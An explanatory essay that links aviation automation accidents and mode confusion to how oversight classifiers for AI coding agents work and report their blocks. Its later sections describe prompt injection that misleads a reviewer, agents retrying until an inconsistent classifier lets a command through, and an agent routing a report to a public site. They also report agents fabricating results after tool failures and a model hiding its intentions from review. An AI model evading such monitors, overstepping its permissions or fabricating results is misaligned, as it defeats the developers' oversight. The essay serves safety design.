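On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units that supply the computers with air data began sending intermittent false values. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, found that two minutes later the computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 passengers were injured. The other two units were working normally, but the software meant to reject bad values had let some through.

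A second dive followed. The crew knew that their warnings were unreliable, but did not know which unit was sending false data to the flight controls. They recovered from both dives, declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about an hour later. They had plenty of height, and because the false values came in bursts, they did not have to counteract the computers' commands continuously.

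Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321, left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigator, two of the plane's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5° during the climb. The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much from it. If two sensors read 4.5° and the third reads x, the average is (9 + x)/3. Each frozen sensor is then ⅓|x − 4.5| from the average, while the working one is twice as far away, at ⅔|x − 4.5|, so the computers rejected the working sensor.

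The protection starts at a smaller angle as the aircraft speeds up. By the time the threshold had fallen to 4.2°, the frozen reading of 4.5° was above it. The commander had noticed the protection band on his speed display rising unusually fast, and the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose a little. The protection took over and kept pushing the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds he said that the aircraft was barely responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay at that altitude.

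The crew checked that their airspeed was correct and searched the emergency handbook, which had no procedure for the situation. They exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had also received the three sensor values automatically. The technicians first suggested switching off the unit connected to the working sensor. The crew did so, but nothing changed, and they switched it back on. Later the technicians realised that the other two sensors might have frozen, and suggested switching off the unit connected to one of them. That left the computers with too little data to run the protection, and it shut down. The autopilot worked again, and the crew flew on to their destination.

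By then 55 minutes had passed since the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. Flight 610 lasted about 11 minutes in all.

In December 2014 Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off two of the three units, and European regulators made it mandatory the next day. Airbus warned that in some cases even pulling the stick all the way back might not stop the nose from dropping. The pilots of flight 1829 had known about the protection and could see its threshold moving, but they had no description of how it could fail and no quick way to turn it off.

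### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch within about five seconds, so a warning would have come too late to help, as at Bilbao. The aircraft lost roughly 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The NTSB later counted 22 people with minor injuries, although Fortune (2025) had reported none.

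JetBlue traced the fault to one of the two computers that control the elevators, which raise or lower the nose, and the ailerons, which bank the aircraft. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* adds that the dive probably happened as control switched between the two computers. On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running software version L104. In the worst case, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the elevators might move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

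European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, and Airbus soon had fewer than 100 left to modify. Most of the 6,000 needed only a quick return to an earlier software version, L103+, but Fortune's sources expected about 1,000 older jets to need new hardware.

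The NTSB is more cautious about the cause in its latest official findings. Its January 2026 text, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists the software's design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention solar radiation. The investigation was still open. SCSC, a group of safety engineers, wrote in a commentary that it was surprising that the new software had caused an upset so soon after its release.

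### Would disclosure have prevented the MAX crashes?

There is a good case that an open flag would have helped the crew of Lion Air 610. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a checklist. MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and started again five seconds later, so the movement did not look continuous. A short description of that pattern might have sent the crew to the right checklist. They might also have learned from it that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. They had stopped MCAS by accident when they extended the flaps, and could have left them extended, at least for as long as their speed allowed.

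The captain also had more than five minutes in which he was coping. But the crew struggled to find a checklist they already knew about, so they might not have remembered a paragraph on MCAS either. The crew of flight 043 managed without such a paragraph, but they had a third pilot to help and had discussed the aircraft's problems with the engineer before take-off.

The Ethiopian 302 crash is much harder to explain by secrecy. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had given all MAX operators the information four months before the Ethiopian crash. Sending a notice to an airline doesn't give its pilots any practice, but the Ethiopian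 crew did use the right switches. By then, MCAS had put the aircraft so far out of trim that the procedure no longer worked.

Comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS from activating on all three 737 flights, whatever the pilots knew. It would have helped more than any other fix. But comparison fails when both sensors are wrong and agree, as two frozen sensors did on Lufthansa 1829. In that case, limiting the system's authority matters because the pilots can still fly the aircraft while they work out what is happening.

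Disclosure would have come third, and its value depends on what the crew are told and when. A message reading "MCAS active" would have reached the Lion Air pilots along with a shaking control column, several warnings and a radio call about their heading. They would also have needed the message to mention the cutout switches.

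## Mode confusion: when the crew misreads what the automation is doing

The pilots of Lion Air 610 had never heard of MCAS, but crews also lose track of automation they trained on and use every day. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds, and an airliner's autopilot has many, including modes for climbing, holding a speed and following a route. Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do next.

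Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as taking an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. On one airliner they discuss, pilots used the same window to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, and the two kinds of entry looked almost alike. At 140 knots, a pilot who wants a 2.5° descent but gets 2,500 feet per minute will descend about four times as fast as intended.

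Their term "mode awareness" means being able to track the automation and anticipate what it will do. A pilot who can read out the current mode but doesn't know what will end it lacks mode awareness. In a word processor, a mode error does no harm until the user presses a key. An autopilot, however, can change modes by itself, on reaching an altitude or to keep the speed within limits, so a pilot can also go wrong by doing nothing.

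### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, turned the idea into something a computer can check. He treats the automation and the operator's mental model as two state machines, each with a set of states and a rule for which state follows each event. Let s be the automation's state and t the state of the operator's model, and let P(s) and Q(t) be what each implies the automation will do next. Start the two in matching states and run them through the same events, including events the operator can't see. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads to a pair (s, t) for which

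P(s) ≠ Q(t).

The operator's model can leave out most of the machine's detail, provided its predictions stay correct.

Suppose a safeguard has two modes, on and off, and one button that switches between them. A brief sensor fault also turns it off without alerting the operator, who doesn't know this can happen.

| Event | Safeguard | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off |
| Operator presses the button | On | On |
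| Brief sensor fault | Off | On |
| Operator presses the button | On | Off |
| Operator presses the button | Off | On |

After the fault, each press of the button does the opposite of what the operator intends. A press meant to turn the safeguard off turns it on, and the next press, meant to turn it back on, turns it off.

A light showing the true mode would help. Rushby tested a similar remedy by giving his simulated pilot a faulty memory, which could flip at any moment, and a light to check before each action. The pilot then made no wrong predictions about the result of an action. But Rushby checked for mismatches only after the pilot had acted, because he considered them unimportant at other times. That is reasonable for a setting the pilot is about to change, but too weak a test for a safeguard, which the operator relies on while doing nothing.

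Rushby's main example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude on the autopilot. This armed altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. At about 4,000 feet he changed how the autopilot controlled the climb. Three seconds later the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. Altitude capture was still disarmed, so nothing remained to stop the climb.

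"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The autopilot's altitude function had in fact armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to this was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window, and nobody could have read and understood that in a tenth of a second.

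Rushby gave a computer program simplified models of this autopilot and of a pilot who believes that altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleague Everett Palmer had already found the flaw by hand, looking for mode changes that happen without a pilot's command. When Rushby added their proposed fix to his model, the program found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture function, and fixing that exposed another mismatch. His final version had only seven states, and real autopilots have far more, so a designer who repairs one surprise by inspection could easily create another.

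Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whom Rushby cites, describe an autopilot whose displays don't show pilots enough to predict the effect of certain actions. Two autopilot states may look identical on a display but respond differently to the same button. If the pilot also had no way of seeing the event that distinguishes them, neither training nor closer attention will help.

### What pilots know about their autopilots

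Sarter and Woods looked for such gaps by sending a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They asked for specific occasions when the flight management system, which can steer the aircraft along a programmed route, had surprised the pilots. The 135 who replied described 28 mode changes they had not commanded. In most of these, the autopilot stopped holding the pilot's selected vertical speed because the airspeed had moved out of range. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of automatic climbs and descents. Pilots with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

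Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Routine tasks gave few of them trouble, but unusual ones did:

- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which would have pushed the power back up. Of the four who did, one didn't know why it was necessary.
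- Seven knew no way of leaving the automatic approach mode, which they might need to do at once to avoid another aircraft.
- When the experimenters cut off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, its symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.

Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a problem. They did not time the delays precisely, but a delay of a few minutes takes up most of a final approach.

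The pilots also seem to have overestimated their knowledge, since they had more trouble in the simulator than earlier surveys would suggest. One remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar modes, so they rarely discover what they have misunderstood. A supervisor's claim to understand a system is therefore weak evidence that they do.

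The A320 was a good test of whether newer automation had solved the problem. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, collected its pilots' accounts of surprises and asked how they monitored the aircraft and what they thought of its flight controls. They report that the automation typically surprised pilots by taking an unexpected action or failing to take an expected one. A320 crews also made mode errors and were surprised by the automation during complete simulated flights, so more capable automation had not removed these problems.

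### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally pressed the go-around lever. This selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away, so the engines gained power and the aircraft stopped descending. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending.

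On many aircraft a hard push would have disconnected the autopilot, but on this A300, in this mode, it did not. The autopilot responded to the push by tilting the horizontal stabiliser further nose-up, almost to its limit. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, another protection increased the engine power, which raised the nose further. The captain took over, but the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

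Unlike in the MD-88 case, the captain at Nagoya had recognised the mode and said so. But the crew did not understand how the autopilot would respond to a push on the column in that mode. A label reading "go-around" could not convey this, and no alarm warned them that the pilot and autopilot were working against each other. In 1993 Airbus had offered a modification that would have let a strong push disconnect the autopilot in this mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it. The modification would have been more useful than a clearer label, because the aircraft would have behaved as the first officer expected.

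The accident led the FAA to have a team study how crews work with automated cockpits. Its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, found weaknesses in pilots' understanding of what their automation could do and in their awareness of its modes. The team treated these as problems of design, training and regulation. Woods and Sarter, who took part, argue in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that "human error" and "too much automation" are both poor diagnoses, because the failure lies in how the crew and the machine work together.

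### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a reduced set of control rules without stall protection. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the protection stayed off for the rest of the flight.

The cockpit displays showed this, and one of the two co-pilots read out part of the message about the lost protections. The other, who was flying, kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. BEA could not establish exactly what the pilot flying believed. Pulling back would have been much safer if the stall protection had still been working, but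 nothing shows he was relying on it.

The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the measured airspeed had fallen below 60 knots and the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot might easily have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall, when it was the first step towards recovery.

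Silence could therefore mean either that the wing was not stalled or that the computers had no usable data. Degani and Heymann worry about this situation, in which two different states look the same to the operator. A separate indication that the stall warning was unavailable would have distinguished the two, although a crew under that much stress might have missed it too.

Airline pilots generally recognise that taking over at such a moment is difficult. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 72% of 151 respondents to a survey by the European regulator found it difficult to regain control when automation reaches its limits and disconnects, and 68% thought the tasks that followed could be beyond a pilot's capabilities. These are opinions from a small sample, but the respondents are the people who have to take over.

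### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode for changing altitude. The autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He responded by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into "HOLD", in which it stays connected but leaves the levers where the pilot put them.

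The pilot believed the automatic throttle would still maintain the approach speed of 137 knots, but nothing was maintaining it. The speed fell to 103 knots, and by the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft was too low. It struck the seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. According to the NTSB, the causes included the crew's inadequate monitoring of the speed, the complexity of the automatic systems, and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described those systems.

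The display showed "HOLD", a label similar to one Sarter and Woods had tested pilots on twenty years earlier. During take-off in a 737-300, the display changes to "THR HOLD" when the automatic throttle stops overriding the pilot's manual inputs. Twelve of their 20 pilots did not mention this label when asked what they expected to see. Anyone who hasn't learned what "HOLD" means could also think the automation is holding the speed.

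The Asiana pilot had previously flown the A320, which adds full thrust automatically when the angle of attack gets too high. He may have expected the aircraft he was now flying to do the same. Rushby suggests looking for such errors in advance by checking a mental model of one aircraft against the actual behaviour of another, then using the mismatches to plan training.

Two months after the crash, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). It drew on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 incident reports and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights, and still found that mode selection and mode awareness were common weaknesses. It also found that pilots regularly correct problems before they become dangerous, so although the accident cases show how mode confusion contributes to disasters, we can't tell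 from them how often it does no harm.

### Why an indicator is not enough

Aircraft already show their modes, usually as short green or white labels at the top of the main flight display. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of changes to these labels. If a flight has ten mode changes and the crew has an independent 30% chance of missing each one, the chance of noticing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. Most missed changes do no harm because the automation is doing what the crew expected, which may be why pilots stop looking for them.

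Woods and Sarter distinguish available data from observable data, which an operator can interpret without much effort. They found that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, and rarely from the mode display. That can leave too little time to recover. They want displays that draw attention to changes, show what the automation will do next, and make an abnormal pattern visible at a glance.

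More alarms could make things worse. If an alarm sounded every time the automation moved the trim, it would go off constantly on normal flights, and pilots would learn to ignore it. Woods and Sarter would rather have a signal when the automation is having trouble handling the situation, nearing the limit of its authority, or working against the pilot on a control surface. The last signal would have sounded at Nagoya. They admit that it is hard to decide when the automation's effort counts as extreme, because a single fixed threshold often triggers the signal too early or too late.

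A common alternative is to tell pilots to watch the display more closely and call out each change. This is easy to introduce, and it would have given the Asiana crew another chance to notice "HOLD", but a pilot who calls out a label may still misunderstand it. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used a field survey of airline pilots to compare two explanations of surprise. One blames an individual pilot's monitoring, and the other treats surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complicated system shared between people and machines. The pilots' accounts fitted the second explanation better, which suggests that telling pilots to pay attention will have a limited effect.

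Reducing the number of modes, or letting automation change modes only with the operator's agreement, would deal with the cause more directly. But Sarter and Woods point out that an operator who must approve every change gets little relief from the automation. Some automatic changes also have to happen faster than a person can agree to them.

### Signals through the stick

A pilot who is looking out of the window can still feel the controls. On an Airbus, however, springs provide the sidestick's resistance, which does not change as the aircraft nears a limit, so the pilot gets no information about the protection by touch. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to add that feedback.

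Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues built a stick that became stiffer and vibrated as the aircraft approached a limit. If the aircraft went well past the safe margin, the protection could also shift the stick's neutral position to guide the pilot towards a correction. Pilots performed better with these signals in both scenarios tested. But the result concerns how well they flew, and a pilot can follow a push from the stick without knowing which protection caused it.

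In *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with professional pilots flying a simulated A320. The pilots faced windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and icing, which can make a wing stall earlier than usual. The stick gave a distinct bump at the edge of the normal range, then more resistance to any movement that would bring the aircraft closer to the limit. It shook at low speed, and it could also move by itself to show the input that was needed. These signals distinguish a warning from an intervention, which a single amber light would not do.

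The same group has since tried other forms. In *Using asymmetric vibrations for feedback on flight envelope protection* (2020), Van Baelen and colleagues used vibrations that differ between the two directions of movement. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (2021) examined changes in resistance and position. No single design is yet the obvious choice. A stronger cue isn't necessarily better, because overly forceful signals can confuse pilots and make them trust the system less.

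Tactile signals also have limits that tuning won't remove. On aircraft with independent sticks, only the pilot holding the stick feels the signal, though linking the two sticks can help the other pilot follow what is happening. A stick that takes its data from a failed sensor will also mislead the pilot as much as a display would. On Air France 447, a stick vibration driven by the same angle-of-attack data as the stall warning would have stopped when the warning did.

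### What the supervisor of an AI agent needs to see

A developer supervising a coding agent is in much the same position as these crews. The oversight layer may have acted without the developer knowing, as the autopilot did on the MD-88, or it may have stopped protecting anything, as on Air France 447 and Asiana 214. If the layer sends a message about each blocked command, the developer can see when it has acted but not when it has failed, because a failed layer sends no messages.

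An hour without a block is weak evidence that the layer is working. Suppose a working layer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the early figure for Claude Code's auto mode, and the agent proposes only harmless ones. If the blocks are independent, the chance that a working layer blocks none of 100 actions is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. A developer who initially saw a 1% chance that the layer was off should raise that estimate only to about 1.5%. After 1,000 actions without a block, the estimate should be about 36%, but by then the agent may have been running unprotected for most of the day.

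So the developer needs a current status as well as a history of interventions. The status should distinguish between a layer that is checking actions, one that someone has switched off, and one that has failed or can check only some kinds of action. It should also show what will cause the status to change. For instance, a developer who leaves auto mode to run one blocked command needs to know whether the protection will come back by itself.

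A green light that goes out when the layer fails would have the same flaw as the vanishing symbols in Sarter and Woods's simulator, because the developer would have to notice that something is missing. A separate program would be safer. It could regularly check that the layer is responding and occasionally send it a harmless test command that it ought to block. If the test gets through, the program can pause the agent and tell the developer why.

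## What a blocked AI agent is told

Like the developer, the agent needs to know what the oversight layer is doing, because its next step after a block depends on the message it receives. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the agent in the code editor Cursor are widely used coding agents that now have a checker to review risky actions in the developer's place. In all three, the agent receives notice of a block and at least a short reason for it.

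### Claude Code's auto mode

Most of what Claude Code does never reaches the classifier. The program first applies the developer's rules, which may allow or forbid particular commands. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. The classifier checks the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that approves every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

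According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't read the files and web pages that the agent has opened, which protects it from prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system will read. But this also means the classifier often can't tell where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

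The version Anthropic first described decides in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. On Anthropic's 10,000 real actions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second look cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of the 52 dangerous cases that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

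In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not asked it to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The safety company Apollo Research later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Those attacks were designed to cause misses, so the 7% is not an update to the 17%.

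When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a denial in place of the command's output, usually with just a rule name such as "[Data Exfiltration]". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Anthropic originally ended unattended runs at this limit, but Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which weakens the safeguard when nobody is watching the run.

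### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox that limits which files its commands can change and whether they can use the network. The agent has to request any further access. *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent, the reviewer, that answers these requests in place of the user. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their output, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything.

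This gives the reviewer more evidence than Anthropic's classifier has, but also exposes it to more text that an attacker could have written. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, prompt injection succeeded in 19.03% of attempts on an OpenAI model with full access and in 5.83% under Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

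Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer method, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The agent therefore interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

Seven denials are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but the team says Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in the wider internal deployment. That figure includes both mistaken and correct denials. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of cases where an agent went further than the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving stolen secrets, uploads or hostile code, and 90.2% when the team also included deletions and data tampering.

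When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction to either continue with a "materially safer" alternative or stop and ask the user. If the review times out, the agent is told instead that a timeout doesn't show the action is unsafe. The distinction is useful because retrying makes sense after a timeout but usually not after a refusal. According to OpenAI, Codex aborts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

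### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor immediately runs commands on the user's approved list, sandboxes other shell commands where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that they chose a small, fast model for the classifier but let it open files, because whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on what the script contains. They tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, and on invented dangerous cases.

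They also ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones that the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. This inconsistency matters a lot when the agent can retry. If a classifier blocks a command four times in ten, and the attempts are independent, an agent that keeps repeating the command will get it through within three attempts 94% of the time, so a limit of three consecutive denials would rarely stop it.

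When Cursor blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try a narrower command or a different tool. If it still concludes that the action makes sense, Cursor's *Run Modes* says that the user gets an approval prompt. Claude Code and Codex count denials to determine when to step in, whereas Cursor's agent can appeal to the user after a single denial. This helps when the classifier is wrong, but it also lets a hijacked agent ask the user for approval.

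Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. We can't calculate a recovery rate from these figures, because one counts actions and the other counts chats. Cursor's block rate is higher than OpenAI's 1%, but this doesn't show that Cursor is stricter, because the two products send different actions for review. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

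### Blocks that the user can lift

Users can't override the Claude Code classifier's ban on sending data to untrusted destinations, which is a hard denial. Most of its other blocks are soft, so users can override them by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A blocked agent needs to be told whether the user can lift the block, because otherwise it may ask for permission the user can't give.

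No instruction to the classifier can override a hard denial, but the classifier still has to detect that a command would leak data. Anthropic's early version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Organisations that want a firmer boundary can write an ordinary deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs. A soft rule isn't enough, because a developer's own exception can override it.

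Soft limits can also disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A user who writes "don't push" creates a soft limit, and the classifier looks for that message each time it checks an action. If condensing removes the message, the limit no longer applies, but the user may go on relying on it, as the MD-88 captain relied on altitude capture. Anthropic recommends a deny rule here too.

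In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a recently denied action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Cursor's users can write instructions in plain English, but these only make its classifier more likely to allow or block an action.

### Why a reason makes a mistake cheap

Suppose an agent tries to delete a temporary folder it created, using a forced delete command with a variable in place of the folder's name. If the variable's value isn't in the text that Claude Code's classifier reads, the classifier can't determine what the command would delete, so it blocks it. An agent that is told this can clear the block with one retry by writing out the full path. After a bare refusal, the agent might repeat the command or conclude that it may not delete the folder at all. Naming the rule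 would help, but the agent would still have to work out that the variable was the problem.

If every block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent mistakes, a session of 500 harmless actions has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰) of at least one mistaken block. After 5,000 harmless actions, the expected number of mistaken blocks is 20, which is Claude Code's limit for a session, so even an agent that takes only harmless actions will eventually reach it.

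In practice, a classifier's mistakes are not independent. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems, for example that a certain server belongs to the company. Explaining the block to the agent won't fix that. The developer has to add the server to the settings, so they also need to hear about the blocks. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that sends a human the whole interaction, including all the feedback the agent received, when the agent runs out of retries.

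The closest thing to a direct test of explanations is the *LEANGUARD* experiment, in which feedback reduced the number of blocked calls. Five Qwen models did customer-service tasks under three conditions:

| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

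Telling agents why an action was denied helped them recover, raising the share of denied actions later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02). The effect on task completion is less certain, because the difference of two percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Bare denials significantly reduced completion compared with no guard, while explained denials did not. Many of the denied actions were ones the agent should never have carried out, so a low recovery rate isn't necessarily a failure.

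A message can also include the next step. The guard in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the broken rule, such as "Check the distance before any booking", and then writes out the call that would satisfy it. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. On retail tasks, Google's Gemma 4 solved 16% without a guard, 19–21% with three other guards that gave less guidance, and 40% with MENTOR. The guards also differed in how they checked actions, so the messages don't account for all of the gap.

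Anand and colleagues also tried something closer to a silent override. A language model produces a command piece by piece, and their "token shield" sets to zero the probability of any piece that would lead only to a forbidden command, so the agent can't propose it. With the token shield, Gemma 4 solved only 25% of the retail tasks. Llama 3.1, a weaker model that often failed to act on written advice, sometimes did better with the shield. Agents using the shield also received advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of silence.

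In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) describe a guard that gives a web agent a verdict, a list of violated rules and an explanation at each step. With the guard, the share of completed tasks that followed the site's policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the code-hosting site GitLab and from 46.8% to 65.3% on shopping sites. They did not test the guard without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

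### What happens when the agent doesn't know

No published experiment seems to compare silent, bare and explained blocks on the same agents. The closest evidence on silent blocks comes from studies of tools that return bad results without an error message. An oversight layer that drops a command and reports success would put the agent in much the same position.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as managing files and booking travel. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference.

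The wrong values did not clearly reduce the number of tasks that ended in the right state. But Kraishan corrupted only the returned values, and the actions had still gone through. When a layer silently drops an action, every later step that depends on it starts from the wrong state. For instance, an agent whose database backup was silently dropped may go on to delete the original.

Other studies show how such errors spread. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents never passed the text of an error message into a later call, but they passed on plausible wrong values from silent failures, treating them as established facts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. It traces these fabrications to agents accepting bad data when they first received it, before any retry, so a later correction might come too late.

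Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a Gemini model for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and then made the tool fail. When the tool reported an error, none of the answers was dishonest. When it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% were. In these answers, the model presented a value that the tool's result couldn't support, blamed a restriction that didn't exist, or repeated the placeholder as though it were the answer. An oversight layer that removes sensitive data from what an agent reads can produce this kind of tool result, so it should tell the agent that it has withheld the value.

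Sethi and colleagues also found a simple remedy. When they required the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers across all types of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction worked because the failed retrievals returned visibly unusable results. It would probably help much less with a false report that a command succeeded, because nothing in the report would look wrong.

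The main objection to telling the agent about a block is that it may look for another route to the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI address this by instructing the agent to respect the boundary, and by stopping it or returning to human approval after repeated denials. These measures are reasonable for an overeager agent, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

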